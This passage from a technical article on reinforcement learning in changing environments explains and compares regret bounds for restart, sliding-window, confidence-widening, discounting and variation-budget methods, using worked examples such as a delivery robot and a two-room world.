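65·25·L^(1/3)·T^(2/3)·√(2·log(T/δ)) < T,

or, after dividing by T^(2/3) and cubing,

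T > L·1625³·(2·log(T/δ))^(3/2).

The bound for scheduled restarts becomes informative after about 2.1 × 10¹² steps with L = 1 and about 2.4 × 10¹³ with L = 10. At a thousand steps per second, an agent would reach the threshold for a fixed world in eight hours and the one for ten segments in about 750 years. An oracle's bound becomes informative once each segment lasts about 30 million steps, while scheduled restarts need more than two trillion steps per segment. For the million-step run with ten segments, the bound with scheduled restarts is about 200 million.

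A restarted agent may perform well before it reaches these thresholds, because the bound covers the worst MDP of a given size and the proof overestimates regret at several points, for example by counting a whole block as lost because of one change. But the delivery robot example shows that part of the problem is real.

In a block of 2,154 steps, the robot can make at most about 700 trips. With a confidence parameter of 0.05/10² = 0.0005, UCRL2's transition intervals rule out no probabilities until the robot has tried a route about 290 times, and they narrow slowly after that. The block ends before UCRL2 can tell the routes apart, and the restart then deletes the little it has learned. The robot probably does not do much better than choosing a route at random each time it is at home, which would give a regret of about 65,000 over the million steps. Always taking the road would give a regret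 of 41,667.

The two-action example did better because it has only one state, so the agent has no transitions to estimate. For the robot, c = DS√A is about 28, which makes the period (cT/2L)^(2/3) 12,600 steps instead of 2,154. The rate L^(1/3)·T^(2/3) describes how regret grows in long runs, but it is a poor way to choose the best period for a particular run.

### Restarts without a model

UCRL2 is model-based: it estimates the rewards and transition probabilities and computes a policy from them. *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applies scheduled restarts to an agent that does not build such a model. The algorithm, RestartQ-UCB, works in episodes of H steps and keeps a table with one entry Q_h(s, a) for each step h, state s and action a. Each entry is an optimistic estimate of the total reward from that point to the end of the episode if the agent acts well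 afterwards. The table takes less memory and computation than a full model.

After a restart, every entry for step h equals H − h + 1, the most reward that the remaining steps could yield. As the agent collects data, it computes a new estimate from the rewards it received and the values of the states it reached, plus a bonus that shrinks roughly in proportion to H/√m, where m is the number of recent tries. This estimate replaces the old entry only if it is lower.

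Between restarts, the entries can only fall. This does no harm if the environment stays fixed, because the true value very probably lies below every estimate. But if an action improves, its entry stays at the old, low value until the next restart, however often the agent tries the action.

Mao and colleagues divide the run into about V^(2/3)·T^(1/3)/(SAH²)^(1/3) blocks, where T is the number of steps and V is the variation budget, the total size of all changes in rewards and transitions. They prove a regret bound of order S^(1/3)·A^(1/3)·V^(1/3)·H·T^(2/3), apart from logarithms. In terms of the number of changes, Gerogiannis and colleagues list the rate as (L − 1)^(1/3)·T^(2/3), which is essentially the same as for restarted UCRL2.

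The first version of the algorithm also required the amount of change within each block as an input, because it added a bonus based on that amount to every estimate. Mao and colleagues reasoned that adding the same amount to every estimate should not change which action looks best, so they removed the bonus and proved that the regret rate stays the same. The designer must still know V or use a variant called Double-Restart Q-UCB, which tries different restart frequencies and adds a regret term of order T^(3/4).

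RestartQ-UCB was tested on a task called the Bidirectional Diabolical Combination Lock, which is designed to make exploration hard. The agent's first action takes it to one of two paths, each five states long. At every state on a path, one action leads onward, and the other leads to a dead end that pays a small reward for the rest of the episode. One path ends in a reward of 1 and the other in 0.25. These two rewards swapped places every 1,000 episodes during a run of 5,000.

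Averaged over 30 runs, RestartQ-UCB collected 1.36 times as much reward as the same algorithm without restarts, and 2.52 times as much as a restarted agent that explored by taking random actions 5% of the time. The 36% gain may be close to the most that restarts could achieve here, because an agent that always took the initially better path would already earn about 70% of the maximum.

Mao and colleagues also tuned the restart frequency for this task, so the agent restarted every 1,000 episodes, exactly when the rewards swapped, as if it knew the schedule of changes in advance. They report that other frequencies gave very similar results, which makes the tuning less of a concern, but five segments of equal length are an easy case. Gerogiannis and colleagues ran harder tests, with up to 659 changes on average in 50,000 episodes. In these tests, RestartQ-UCB earned less reward than their own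 method, which restarts when it detects a change.

### Keeping some of what the agent has learned

*Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) proposes three remedies for two inefficiencies in RestartQ-UCB. Each restart erases everything the agent has learned, and restarts happen on schedule even when the current policy is still the best.

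A partial restart raises each entry of the table only as far as the changes could have raised its true value. If only rewards change, and by at most 0.75 in total, an entry of 0.25 goes up to 1. If that entry is for the first step of a five-step episode, a full restart would raise it to 5, and the agent would need many tries to bring it down again. The method assumes that the designer knows the variation budgets for rewards and transitions. If the designer overestimates them to be safe, a partial restart becomes nearly a full one.

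An adaptive restart happens only when it seems likely to pay off. The agent first measures how many episodes it needs to learn the task, and uses this number as the length of a window. It records the reward r_L from the first window, when it was still learning, the highest reward r_B from any window so far, and the reward r_C from the latest window. If m windows remain in the run, it restarts when

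m·r_C < r_L + (m − 1)·r_B.

The left side is the reward the agent expects if it carries on, and the right side is the reward it expects if it spends one window relearning and then performs at its best. Suppose r_L = 10, r_B = 100 and r_C = 80. With five windows left, the agent compares 400 with 410 and restarts. With four left, it compares 320 with 310 and carries on, because too little time remains to make up the reward it would lose while relearning.

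Selective restarts combine both ideas and adjust only the table entries on the path that led the agent to a state where its estimates have shifted. Nonaka and colleagues paired them with a different learning algorithm, RandomizedQ, which updates its table more often and explores by randomizing its estimates.

Nonaka and colleagues compared these methods with RestartQ-UCB on randomly generated MDPs and on a combination lock with five actions per state, where the changes came every 1,001 episodes. Adaptive and partial restarts together reduced dynamic regret by 74% on the random MDPs and by 45% on the lock. Selective restarts with RandomizedQ reduced it by 91% on the lock. They attribute much of the gain from combining adaptive and partial restarts to RestartQ-UCB restarting very often, usually when its policy was still earning the maximum.

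The evidence is limited to five trials in each of two kinds of environment. The 91% figure also reflects a change of learning algorithm, so it doesn't measure the effect of selective restarts alone. RestartQ-UCB itself performed best with δ = 2, which reduces the exploration bonus to zero, so the proof of its regret bound no longer applies. Optimism then comes only from the high starting values after each restart. This fits the calculations for UCRL2, where confidence terms large enough for the proof leave the agent little time to use what it learns.

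None of the three methods has a regret guarantee, and Nonaka and colleagues note that adaptive restarts can do worse than scheduled ones in unfavourable environments. One weakness is that adaptive restarts respond only to a fall in reward. If the bridge reopens while the robot is using the road, the robot still earns 1/4 per step and nothing triggers a restart. A scheduled restart would make the robot try both routes again, whatever it had observed. Nonaka and colleagues suggest adaptive restarts for changes that lower the reward and occasional scheduled ones as a safeguard.

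## Forgetting old data with a sliding window

A restart deletes all the agent's data at once, including the most recent. With a sliding window, the agent keeps the data from the last W steps and ignores everything older, so old data drop out one step at a time. Gajane and colleagues added such a window to UCRL2 and called the result SW-UCRL.

### Counting only the last W steps

When an episode starts, SW-UCRL sets N(s, a) to the number of times the agent took action a in state s during the previous W steps. The estimates r̂ and p̂ use only those samples. The confidence intervals use the UCRL2 formulas with this N(s, a) in the denominator, and extended value iteration finds the policy as before.

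The doubling rule still ends each episode, but the visit counts it uses now add up to at most W. Each step of an episode uses up one of these counted visits, so no episode can last more than W steps. The agent therefore changes its policy more often. With a window of 2,154 steps, the delivery robot may use about 50,000 policies in a million steps, compared with at most 196 under UCRL2.

In the two-action example, the favourite's mean reward drops from 0.8 to 0.2, while the alternative's is 0.5. If we ignore the confidence intervals, the favourite's average over the window falls to 0.5 when half of its tries in the window date from after the change. With W = 2,154, that takes 1,077 tries, and the agent loses 323 in reward, compared with 30,000 for an agent that keeps all its data. An episode already under way can delay the switch by up to W more steps.

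The window also makes the agent retry neglected actions. Once an action's most recent try has left the window, its confidence interval covers every possible reward, and the optimistic agent tries it again in the next episode. A robot using the road would therefore test the bridge again within about 2W steps, whether or not anything had changed.

This retesting reduces the agent's reward while the environment stays the same. In the two-action example, an agent that reconsidered its choice at every step would take the worse action in about 250 of any 2,154 steps, nearly as many as if it restarted every 2,154 steps. The agent therefore loses about as much reward by forgetting gradually as by forgetting everything at once.

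### The bound and the best window

Gajane and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(T) ≤ 2(L − 1)W + 66.12·⌈T/√W⌉·D·S·√(A·log(T/δ)),

provided W is at least SA and not extremely small in other respects.

The first term is the loss from the L − 1 changes. The episodes that start while old data remain in the window all start within W steps of the change, and the last one ends within another W steps, so 2W covers the loss from each change. Gajane and colleagues get the same 2W by arguing that a change affects only the episode in which it happens and the next one, each at most W steps long, but more than two episodes can start while old data remain in the window.

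The second term is the regret from learning with limited data. In a fixed Markov decision process, UCRL2 has a regret of order DS√(AW) over W steps. An agent that never has more than W steps of data incurs roughly this much regret in each of the T/W stretches of length W, for a total of DS√A·T/√W.

A longer window increases the first term and reduces the second. If we write C for D·S·√(A·log(T/δ)) and set the derivative with respect to W to zero, we get 2(L − 1) = 33.06·C·T/W^(3/2), and so

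W = (16.53·C·T/(L − 1))^(2/3).

With this window, the bound becomes

R(T) ≤ 38.94·(L − 1)^(1/3)·(C·T)^(2/3),

which is of order L^(1/3)·T^(2/3)·D^(2/3)·S^(2/3)·A^(1/3), up to logarithms.

This improves on the factor D·S·√A in the published bound for scheduled restarts, because the window's length grows with D, S and A, giving the agent more time to learn a larger MDP. Gajane and colleagues remark that a better restart schedule might achieve the same improvement, and restarting with period (cT/2L)^(2/3) does. The exponent of T is the same for both methods because both trade off regret after changes against regret from relearning.

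For the five-state MDP with ten segments from the previous section, the sliding window's regret bound falls below T after about 1.8 × 10¹⁰ steps. At a thousand steps per second, that takes seven months, compared with 750 years for scheduled restarts.

For the million-step run, however, the bound is still useless. The formula gives the delivery robot a window of about 357,000 steps, longer than three segments, and a regret bound of 19 million.

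The formula also requires the diameter, which an agent in an unknown environment does not know. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* ran SW-UCRL as a baseline and chose the diameter by searching for the value that earned the most reward. This search takes repeated runs, which a designer can do in a simulator, so it is not available to an agent that gets only one run.

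Gajane and colleagues also restate their result as the number of steps needed for the average regret per step to fall below ε. This number is proportional to (L − 1)·D²S²A/ε³, up to logarithmic factors. Halving ε therefore requires about eight times as many steps, compared with four times as many for UCRL2 in an unchanging MDP.

A cleverer proof could probably not lower the exponent 2/3 for this kind of algorithm. Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, studied SW-UCB, a sliding-window algorithm for bandits, the case with only one state. They proved that for every window length from A to T there is a problem with at most one change on which its regret is at least

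(1/20)·min{ T, (A·log T)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) }.

For a short window, the hard problem is one that never changes, in which one arm is better than the others by so little that the agent needs to spend a fixed share of every window on the worse arms. For a long window, the hard problem has one change, after which an inferior arm gets the highest index and keeps it until the old data leave the window. As the window length W grows, the loss on the first problem falls and the loss on the second rises. At the best W, both are of order T^(2/3).

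Another bandit algorithm, EXP3.S, has regret of only about √(AT), up to logarithmic factors, on all problems with at most one change. The window therefore causes the extra regret, even though problems with so few changes are fairly easy. With two arms and a million steps, the lower bound is only about 1,500, so the difference matters mainly in very long runs.

### Windows in experiments

Gajane and colleagues tested SW-UCRL on 1,000 randomly generated problems with five states, three actions and 100,000 steps. They set δ to 0.1 and used either two or four changes at regular intervals. They compared SW-UCRL with two versions of UCRL2, one restarted on the schedule of Jaksch and colleagues and the other restarted every W steps.

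SW-UCRL had the lowest average regret in both cases. With two changes, the two restarted versions were only slightly worse. With four changes, restarting every W steps clearly beat the older schedule and brought regret closer to that of SW-UCRL. The length of the agent's memory seems to matter more than whether it forgets gradually or all at once. The regret curves flattened as the agents learned and rose again after each change. Gajane and colleagues published only these curves, not a table of final values.

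The window lengths are unclear. Gajane and colleagues report using log_A S − 3 as the diameter in the formula for W, but this is negative for five states and three actions. Even a diameter of 1, the smallest possible, would give a window of 89,000 steps for two changes and 56,000 for four. With windows that long, an agent would barely forget anything during a run of 100,000 steps, so the experiment is weak evidence for the formula.

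Researchers have since applied windows to continuous control, where states and actions are quantities such as angles and torques. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026) proved a regret bound for agents that predict the next state with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty. They found that the estimated uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, even if the data are out of date, so the agent can be confident but wrong, as UCRL2 is after a change. If the agent uses either a window or regular resets to limit its memory to about √N episodes, its regret over N episodes grows roughly like N^(3/4), as long as the total change in the dynamics stays small.

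In one simulation, an agent had to swing up a pendulum with a motor that lost half its maximum torque from the tenth episode on. Agents with a window or resets recovered, while an agent that kept all its data went on losing reward at a steady rate. The results were similar for simulated robots whose motors weakened.

Iten and colleagues also tested resets, though not windows, on a real remote-controlled car that had to park while its maximum throttle declined from episode 14 onward. After 30 episodes, the agent with resets could park, but the agent that kept all its data could not. In their neural-network version, they also moved the network's parameters part of the way back to random values at intervals, so discarding old data may not account for the whole gain. Most of the changes they tested were gradual, and they leave sudden shifts in these larger tasks to future work.

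### Data from a world that never existed

A window can still contain data from several environments. In a bandit this does limited harm, because an average of old and new rewards lies between them. With several states, the averages can combine into an MDP unlike any the agent has been in. Cheung and colleagues show this with a two-state, two-action example.

In one example, the states are two rooms, each with a red and a blue button. In world 1, the red button does nothing and the blue one takes the agent to the other room. In world 2, the buttons swap roles. Both worlds have a diameter of 1, since one press is always enough to change rooms. The window contains W steps, and the world switches after every W/4 of them.

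| Quarter | World | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Presses red in room 1 and stays there |
| 2 | 2 | Presses red once and moves to room 2, then presses blue and stays there |
| 3 | 1 | Presses red in room 2 and stays there |
| 4 | 2 | Presses red once and moves to room 1, then presses blue and stays there |

The agent has changed rooms only twice in W steps. In each room, it estimates that red works with probability 1/(W/4 + 1) and that blue never works. For W = 10,000, the estimated MDP has a diameter of 2,501, although at any moment a single press would change rooms.

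Each estimate is a correct average of what the agent saw, but the agent tried each button almost only when that button did nothing. The data on red come mostly from world 1 and the data on blue mostly from world 2, so the combined estimates describe a third world in which neither button works.

The confidence intervals reduce the effect but do not remove it. With T = 1,000,000, W = 10,000 and the intervals of Cheung and colleagues, the most favourable plausible MDP lets the agent change rooms with a probability of about 0.22 per press, so its diameter is about 4.6. The intervals narrow as the window grows, and with a window of a million steps the diameter is about 46. In general, every plausible MDP has a diameter of at least order √(W/log W).

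This undermines the proof behind UCRL2, which needs a plausible MDP with a small diameter to limit the span of the values. Without one, the same errors in the transition estimates may add far more regret. The agent's estimates may give it no good reason to go to a better room that is one press away.

In this example, Cheung and colleagues choose the agent's presses to fit the switches badly. They show that some policy can produce such data, but not that SW-UCRL would follow that policy or that its regret would be large.

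### Widening the intervals

Their algorithm, SWUCRL2-CW, fixes this by making the agent more optimistic. It uses confidence widening, which adds a fixed amount η to the width of every transition interval, however much data the agent has. In the example with the buttons, the agent can always assume that a button works with probability at least η/2, so some plausible MDP has a diameter of at most 2/η, however long the window is. SWUCRL2-CW also ends an episode whenever the step number is a multiple of W.

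If the current transition probabilities lie within the widened intervals, the plausible set contains an MDP with diameter at most D, and the usual argument works. If they lie outside, either the ordinary intervals have failed by chance or the transitions have changed by more than η within the window. The summed change B_p in the transition probabilities limits how often such large changes can happen, so the loss in the affected episodes is at most of order B_p·W/η.

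Widening has a price, because the agent may now be too optimistic by η at every step, which adds up to order D·η·T. Ignoring D, the two losses balance at η = √(B_p·W/T). If the designer knows the total variation budget and chooses W in proportion to √T, the regret is of order

D·(B_r + B_p)^(1/4)·S^(2/3)·A^(1/2)·T^(3/4).

For the delivery robot, B_p is 18, and the formulas of Cheung and colleagues give a W of about 2,850 and an η of about 0.23. Even if every crossing in the window had failed, the robot would add 12 percentage points to its estimate of the chance that the bridge is open, on top of the ordinary confidence interval.

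Widening is unnecessary if, for any two states, some action leads directly from one to the other with probability at least ζ at all times. *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019), an extended version of the same work, makes this assumption. Pooled data then preserve the connection between the states, and the regret without widening grows like T^(2/3) instead of T^(3/4), with 1/ζ in place of the diameter.

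They give the example of a shop whose daily demand can take any value up to its storage capacity, each with probability at least ζ. If the shop fills its shelves, it can end the day with any stock level. The two-room example violates the assumption because neither button works in both worlds. The robot example violates it too, since the robot cannot get from the near stretch of road to home in one step.

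SWUCRL2-CW was tested on a problem with two states, two actions and 5,000 steps, in which rewards and transitions rose and fell in waves. It was given the variation budgets. Averaged over 50 runs, it collected at least 20% more reward than either UCRL2 or UCRL2 restarted every 292 steps, except when transitions changed quickly and rewards changed slowly, where the gain was 12%. A variant that tunes the window and η automatically did as well or better in most cases.

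Cheung and colleagues credit widening for the algorithm's robustness to changing transitions. But they did not test a sliding window without widening, so the robustness could come from the window alone.

### Why the bound for abrupt changes survives

The world with the buttons is a piecewise-stationary MDP, since it changes abruptly and only three times in W steps. The bound for SW-UCRL still applies, because the proof counts the agent's reward as zero in every episode where the window contains data from before a change, however misleading the pooled data are. In all other episodes, the window lies within one segment, so the data come from a single MDP with a diameter of at most D.

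This works as long as changes are rare compared with the length of the window. With nine changes and a window of 2,154 steps, the proof counts at most about 39,000 of a million steps as lost. If the process changed slightly at every step, every window would contain mixed data and the proof would count the whole run as lost. Widening makes a bound possible in that case, but the bound grows as T^(3/4) instead of T^(2/3), which is about 3 times larger for a million steps. A designer who expects only a few abrupt changes has no reason to use widening.

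### Discounting old data

A window gives each observation full weight for W steps and then none. Discounting reduces the weight gradually, so an observation made k steps ago has weight γ^k, with γ slightly below 1. The weights add up to at most 1/(1 − γ), which corresponds to the window length W. Discounting also needs less memory, because the agent can multiply its running totals by γ at each step instead of storing the last W observations.

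With a discount factor of γ = 0.9995, the weights add up to about 2,000. If an agent keeps taking the same action after a change, new data make up half of its discounted average after about 1,390 steps, compared with 1,000 steps for a window of 2,000. After 2,000 steps the window contains only new data, but old data still have 37% of the weight under discounting. Discounting never removes old data completely, so a proof must also bound their remaining effect on the estimates.

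*Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Touati and Vincent, 2020) points out gaps in earlier proofs for forgetting methods in linear bandits and proposes a fix. It applies discounting to episodic MDPs whose rewards and transitions are linear functions of d known features, so there can be far more states than a table could hold. Its algorithm, OPT-WLSVI, has a regret of order d^(5/4)·H²·Δ^(1/4)·T^(3/4) over T episodes of H steps, where Δ measures the total change in the MDP, whether slow or abrupt. The exponents of T and Δ are the same as for confidence widening.

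## How the size of the changes enters the bound

The bounds for scheduled restarts and sliding windows depend on the number of changes, L, but not on their size. A shift of 0.001 in one mean reward counts as much as the closing of the bridge, because in both cases the proofs bound the regret over a whole block of steps by its maximum possible value. Ortner and colleagues replaced L with a measure of the total change in the MDP.

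### The variation budget

They measure changes in rewards and transitions separately:

V_r = Σ over t of max over s, a of |r_{t+1}(s, a) − r_t(s, a)|

V_p = Σ over t of max over s, a of Σ over s′ of |p_{t+1}(s′ | s, a) − p_t(s′ | s, a)|.

The total variation budget is V = V_r + V_p. In the two-action example, the favourite's drop from 0.8 to 0.2 adds 0.6 to V. The delivery robot's nine changes affect only the transitions, so V = V_p = 18. Each change adds at most 1 to V_r and at most 2 to V_p, so V is at most 3(L − 1).

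Only the largest change at each step counts, so V grows by 0.1 whether one reward falls by 0.1 or all of them do. V also doesn't depend on how a change is spread over time, so a reward that falls by 0.6 in one step adds as much to V as one that falls by 0.0006 a thousand times. Like L, V includes changes that don't affect what the agent should do. If the robot's payment per parcel fell from 1 to 0.9, V would grow by 0.1, although the best route would stay the same.

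### Why a small change does limited harm

Suppose a change alters every mean reward by at most ε_r and every transition distribution by a total deviation of at most ε_p. Ortner and colleagues show that the best average reward then moves by a limited amount:

|ρ*(new) − ρ*(old)| ≤ ε_r + D·ε_p.

To see why, suppose the agent keeps the old best policy after the change. Each step now earns at most ε_r less than before. It may also lead to worse states more often, but the values of any two states differ by at most D, so the expected value of the next state falls by at most D·ε_p. The old policy therefore still earns at least ρ*(old) − ε_r − D·ε_p per step, and the new best policy earns at least as much. Swapping the two MDPs in the same argument gives the bound in the other direction.

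The same argument bounds the per-step loss g of a frozen policy. If the policy was optimal before the change, g is at most 2(ε_r + D·ε_p) afterwards. An agent therefore loses little per step, however long a tiny change goes unnoticed.

For the robot, the inequality is very loose. If its chance of getting across the bridge falls from 1 to 0.99, the total deviation is 0.02, and with D = 4 the inequality allows the average reward to fall by 0.08. It actually falls by about 0.002, partly because the values of the robot's states differ by at most 2/3, far less than D, and partly because the robot crosses the bridge on only one step in three.

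In other MDPs, the factor D reflects a real effect, because a small change in the transition probabilities can change the average reward by much more. Suppose a poor state has reward 0, a rich state has reward 1, and the agent moves between them with probability 0.01 per step in each direction. The diameter is 100 and the average reward is 0.5. If the probability of moving from poor to rich rises to 0.011, the total deviation is only 0.002, but the average reward rises by 0.024. Each extra arrival in the rich state yields about 100 consecutive rewards. Raising every reward by 0.002 would raise the average by only 0.002.

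*Selecting Near-Optimal Approximate State Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Ortner, Maillard and Ryabko, 2014) proves an earlier version of the inequality for agents that use a simplified model of their environment. If the simplified rewards and transitions are off by less than ε, the best average reward is off by at most ε(D + 1). The paper also gives a three-state example in which merging two similar states shifts the average reward by more than εD/56, so no proof can remove the factor D.

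Summing the inequality over the run shows that ρ* moves by at most V_r + D·V_p in total. For the robot this limit is 72, while ρ* moves by 1/12 at each of nine changes, or 0.75 in total. The inequality is useful for small changes, but for large ones its limit is often above 1, the most an average reward can move at a single change.

### Restarting on a schedule set by V

Ortner and colleagues' algorithm, Variation-aware UCRL, restarts UCRL2 at the start of each block. The blocks grow, as they do in Jaksch and colleagues' method, but block i lasts ⌈i²/V²⌉ steps. With V = 18, a million steps contain about 990 blocks, and the last ones are about 3,000 steps long. If V is at most 1/√T, which is 0.001 here, the first block covers the whole run and the agent never restarts.

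Within a block, the agent also widens its confidence intervals. If v_r and v_p are the amounts by which rewards and transitions change during the block, an MDP is plausible if

|r̃(s, a) − r̂(s, a)| ≤ v_r + √( 8 log(8SAt³/δ) / max{1, N(s, a)} )

Σ over s′ of |p̃(s′ | s, a) − p̂(s′ | s, a)| ≤ v_p + √( 8S log(8SAt³/δ) / max{1, N(s, a)} ).

Confidence widening, by contrast, adds the same η to the transition intervals throughout the run. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of Variation-aware UCRL satisfies

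R(T) ≤ 74·V^(1/3)·T^(2/3)·D·S·√(A·log(16S²AT⁵/δ)).

The proof first shows that widening the intervals restores optimism. The agent's estimates mix data from different versions of the MDP, but the mixture differs from each version by at most v_r and v_p. The widened intervals therefore contain every MDP that the agent meets in the block, with high probability. Even a policy that switches whenever the MDP changes can then earn at most D more in total reward than the optimistic forecast.

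This optimism has a cost. In a block of θ steps, the regret is at most

32·D·S·√(A·θ·log(8SAθ³/δ)) + 2θ(v_r + D·v_p).

The square-root term is the usual regret of learning in a fixed MDP. The other term comes from the same reasoning as the limit on ρ*. The chosen MDP may differ from the real one by v_r and v_p because the data are mixed, and by the same amounts again because of the widening.

There are about V^(2/3)·T^(1/3) blocks, so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the square roots of their lengths sum to order V^(1/3)·T^(2/3). The longest block lasts about (T/V)^(2/3) steps, and the changes within all blocks sum to at most V, so they add at most order D·V·(T/V)^(2/3) = D·V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) to the regret. This last step improves on the proof for L because a change of size ε now adds at most about 2Dε times the length of its block, whereas the earlier proof counted the whole block as regret.

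As written, the bound goes to zero when V does. This cannot be right, because an agent in an MDP that never changes still has to learn, and its regret is of order √T. Wei and Luo give the rate as V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + √T, which leaves √T when V is zero. The constants are again large. For an MDP with five states, two actions and a diameter of 5, with V = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound falls below T only after about 300 billion steps.

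The algorithm must also know V to set its schedule. To widen its intervals, it must know v_r and v_p for every block, a requirement that Cheung and colleagues single out. In a piecewise-stationary MDP, an agent given those values would know how large each change is and, to within one block, when it happens. The designer can supply upper limits instead, but the regret bound then grows with those limits.

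Ortner and colleagues also consider not widening the intervals, so that the agent needs to know only V. The bound keeps its form, but D is replaced by the largest diameter among all MDPs that mix transition data from different steps. In an example much like the two rooms with swapped buttons, that diameter is infinite. SWUCRL2-CW avoids both problems, but its bound has a worse rate, which gives about 65,000 for the robot instead of 26,000.

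### Counting changes or measuring them

Because V is at most 3(L − 1), the rate V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) is never more than about 1.4 times L^(1/3)·T^(2/3), the rate for restarts scheduled by L. It can be far smaller. A more demanding comparison is with √(LT), the rate of an oracle that restarts exactly at the change points. Measuring beats counting if

V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) < √(LT).

Raising both sides to the sixth power gives V²T⁴ < L³T³, and therefore

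V < L^(3/2)/√T.

For a million steps and ten segments, the threshold is about 0.03, or about 0.01 if we include the extra √T in the variation rate. The robot's budget of 18 is far above both.

If all changes have the same size ε, then V is about Lε, and the condition becomes ε < √(L/T). With segments of equal length n, the threshold is 1/√n, or about 0.003 for n = 100,000. This is roughly the error in a mean reward estimated from n noisy observations. Larger changes are worth handling one by one, but restarting for a smaller change gains little because an agent could hardly detect it even with a whole segment of data.

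Two variations on the two-action example show the difference. In one, the favourite's reward drops once from 0.8 to 0.2. In the other, both actions start at 0.5, and the favourite's reward falls by 0.00001 at each of a thousand evenly spaced change points. The table gives the rates for a million steps, omitting constants.

| World | L | V | Restarts by L: L^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | Oracle: √(LT) | Variation: V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + √T |
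|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One drop of 0.6 | 2 | 0.6 | 12,600 | 1,400 | 9,400 |
| A thousand drops of 0.00001 | 1,001 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 31,600 | 3,200 |
| The robot's bridge | 10 | 18 | 21,500 | 3,200 | 27,200 |

With a single drop, the oracle needs to start learning only twice. Variation-aware UCRL starts about 100 times, because a budget of 0.6 also allows for many smaller changes spread over the run.

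After a thousand tiny drops, the favourite is only 0.01 below the alternative. An agent that always takes the favourite loses 0.005 per step on average, or 5,000 in total, and no agent can do worse. Both rates based on L are far above 5,000, so they are uninformative. Variation-aware UCRL restarts only six times, and its rate is the only one of the three below 5,000. Even the oracle would do better not to restart at every drop, since it would discard useful data every thousand steps.

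Neither L nor V suits an environment with one large drop and a thousand tiny ones, because the tiny drops make L large and the large one makes V large. *On Non-Stationary Dynamic Pricing* (2026), a study of sellers who set prices while demand changes, notes that frequent small changes can make it statistically impossible to identify every change point, but its algorithm doesn't need to find them all. The algorithm's regret bound uses both the number of segments and the total variation, and matches the lower bound for that pricing problem up to logarithmic factors.

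*Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) derives bandit regret rates that depend on both the variation and the variance of the rewards. When rewards are less noisy, the agent needs fewer samples to estimate an arm's reward, but it must still check the arms it neglects.

### Why transition changes cost more

Variation-aware UCRL's final bound adds V_r and V_p, although the bound for a single block multiplies only the transition part by D. In the episodic setting, Wei and Luo's measure of change for one of their algorithms weights transition changes H times as heavily as reward changes, where H is the episode length. A reward change affects only what the agent earns on a step, while a transition change also affects where it goes next. When transitions change, pooling data from before and after the change can also make states seem almost disconnected.

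Chen and Luo (2022), in *Near-Optimal Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, found that the difference can be larger than this reasoning implies. They studied the stochastic shortest path problem, in which every episode starts in the same state and lasts until the agent reaches a goal. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to keep the total low. Let B be the highest expected cost of reaching the goal from any state under the best policy, and let H* be the highest expected number of steps from the starting state under that policy. With K episodes and total changes V_c in the costs and V_p in the transitions, they prove that in the worst case every algorithm has a regret of at least order

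(B·S·A·H*·(V_c + B²·V_p))^(1/3)·K^(2/3).

Chen and Luo show that the changes can shift the expected cost from the starting state by at most (V_c + B·V_p)·H*. This bound weights transition changes by B, but the regret contains B², which surprised them. The extra factor of B arises because transition changes are harder to detect as well as more harmful.

The proof uses an environment in which the agent picks one of many rooms at the start of each episode. Suppose that on each step in a room, the agent incurs a cost of 1 with probability 0.1 and exits to the goal with probability 0.01. A visit then lasts 100 steps and costs 10 on average. After 100 visits to a room, the agent has seen the costs of about 10,000 steps, enough to estimate the cost of a visit to within about 0.3 if it knows the exit probability. If it doesn't, it must estimate that probability from only 100 exits, so its estimate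 of the cost of a visit is off by about 10%, or 1.

A change in the exit probability can therefore hide a larger loss while using less of the budget. Shifting the cost of a visit by 0.3 requires a change of 0.003 in the cost per step, whereas shifting it by about 1 requires the exit probability to rise from 0.01 to 0.011, a total deviation of only 0.002. With B = 10, transition changes have 100 times the weight of cost changes in the lower bound. Because of the cube root, the same budget causes about 4.6 times as much regret when used on transitions.

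Chen and Luo therefore keep separate data for costs and transitions and delete them on separate schedules. Their simpler algorithm nearly matches the lower bound, but its regret depends on the longest expected time to the goal from any state, not just from the starting state. Their more complicated algorithm penalizes policies that take too long and tests for large changes, which closes this gap up to logarithmic factors and lower-order terms.

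Both algorithms must know V_c and V_p in advance. If the two budgets are equal, the schedules keep cost data B^(1/3) times as long as transition data, which is twice as long when B = 8. An agent that deletes both kinds of data at the same time must either discard cost data that are still useful or keep transition data that are already misleading.

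## How low the regret can go

Scheduled restarts and sliding windows have regret of order L^(1/3)·T^(2/3), while an oracle that restarts at the change points has regret of order √(LT). In the worst case, no algorithm can beat this rate, even if it knows when every change happens.

### The most harmful size of change

Suppose a change makes the agent's usual action worse than an alternative by ε per step, and the next change is n steps away. If the agent never notices, it loses εn. To notice, it has to distinguish a difference of ε from the random noise in the rewards, which takes about 1/ε² observations. It loses ε with each observation, so it loses about 1/ε before it switches. The regret from the change is therefore about the smaller of these two losses, min(εn, 1/ε). The table gives this regret for a segment of 100,000 steps.

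| Size of change ε | Loss if never noticed, εn | Loss while noticing, 1/ε | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.00316 | 316 | 316 | 316 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 60,000 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The regret from a change is highest when the two losses are equal, at ε = 1/√n, where it is √n. If each of L segments starts with a change of this size, the total regret is L·√(T/L) = √(LT), or about 3,160 for a million steps in ten segments. Medium-sized changes add the most regret because smaller ones add little even if the agent never notices them, and it notices larger ones after a few steps.

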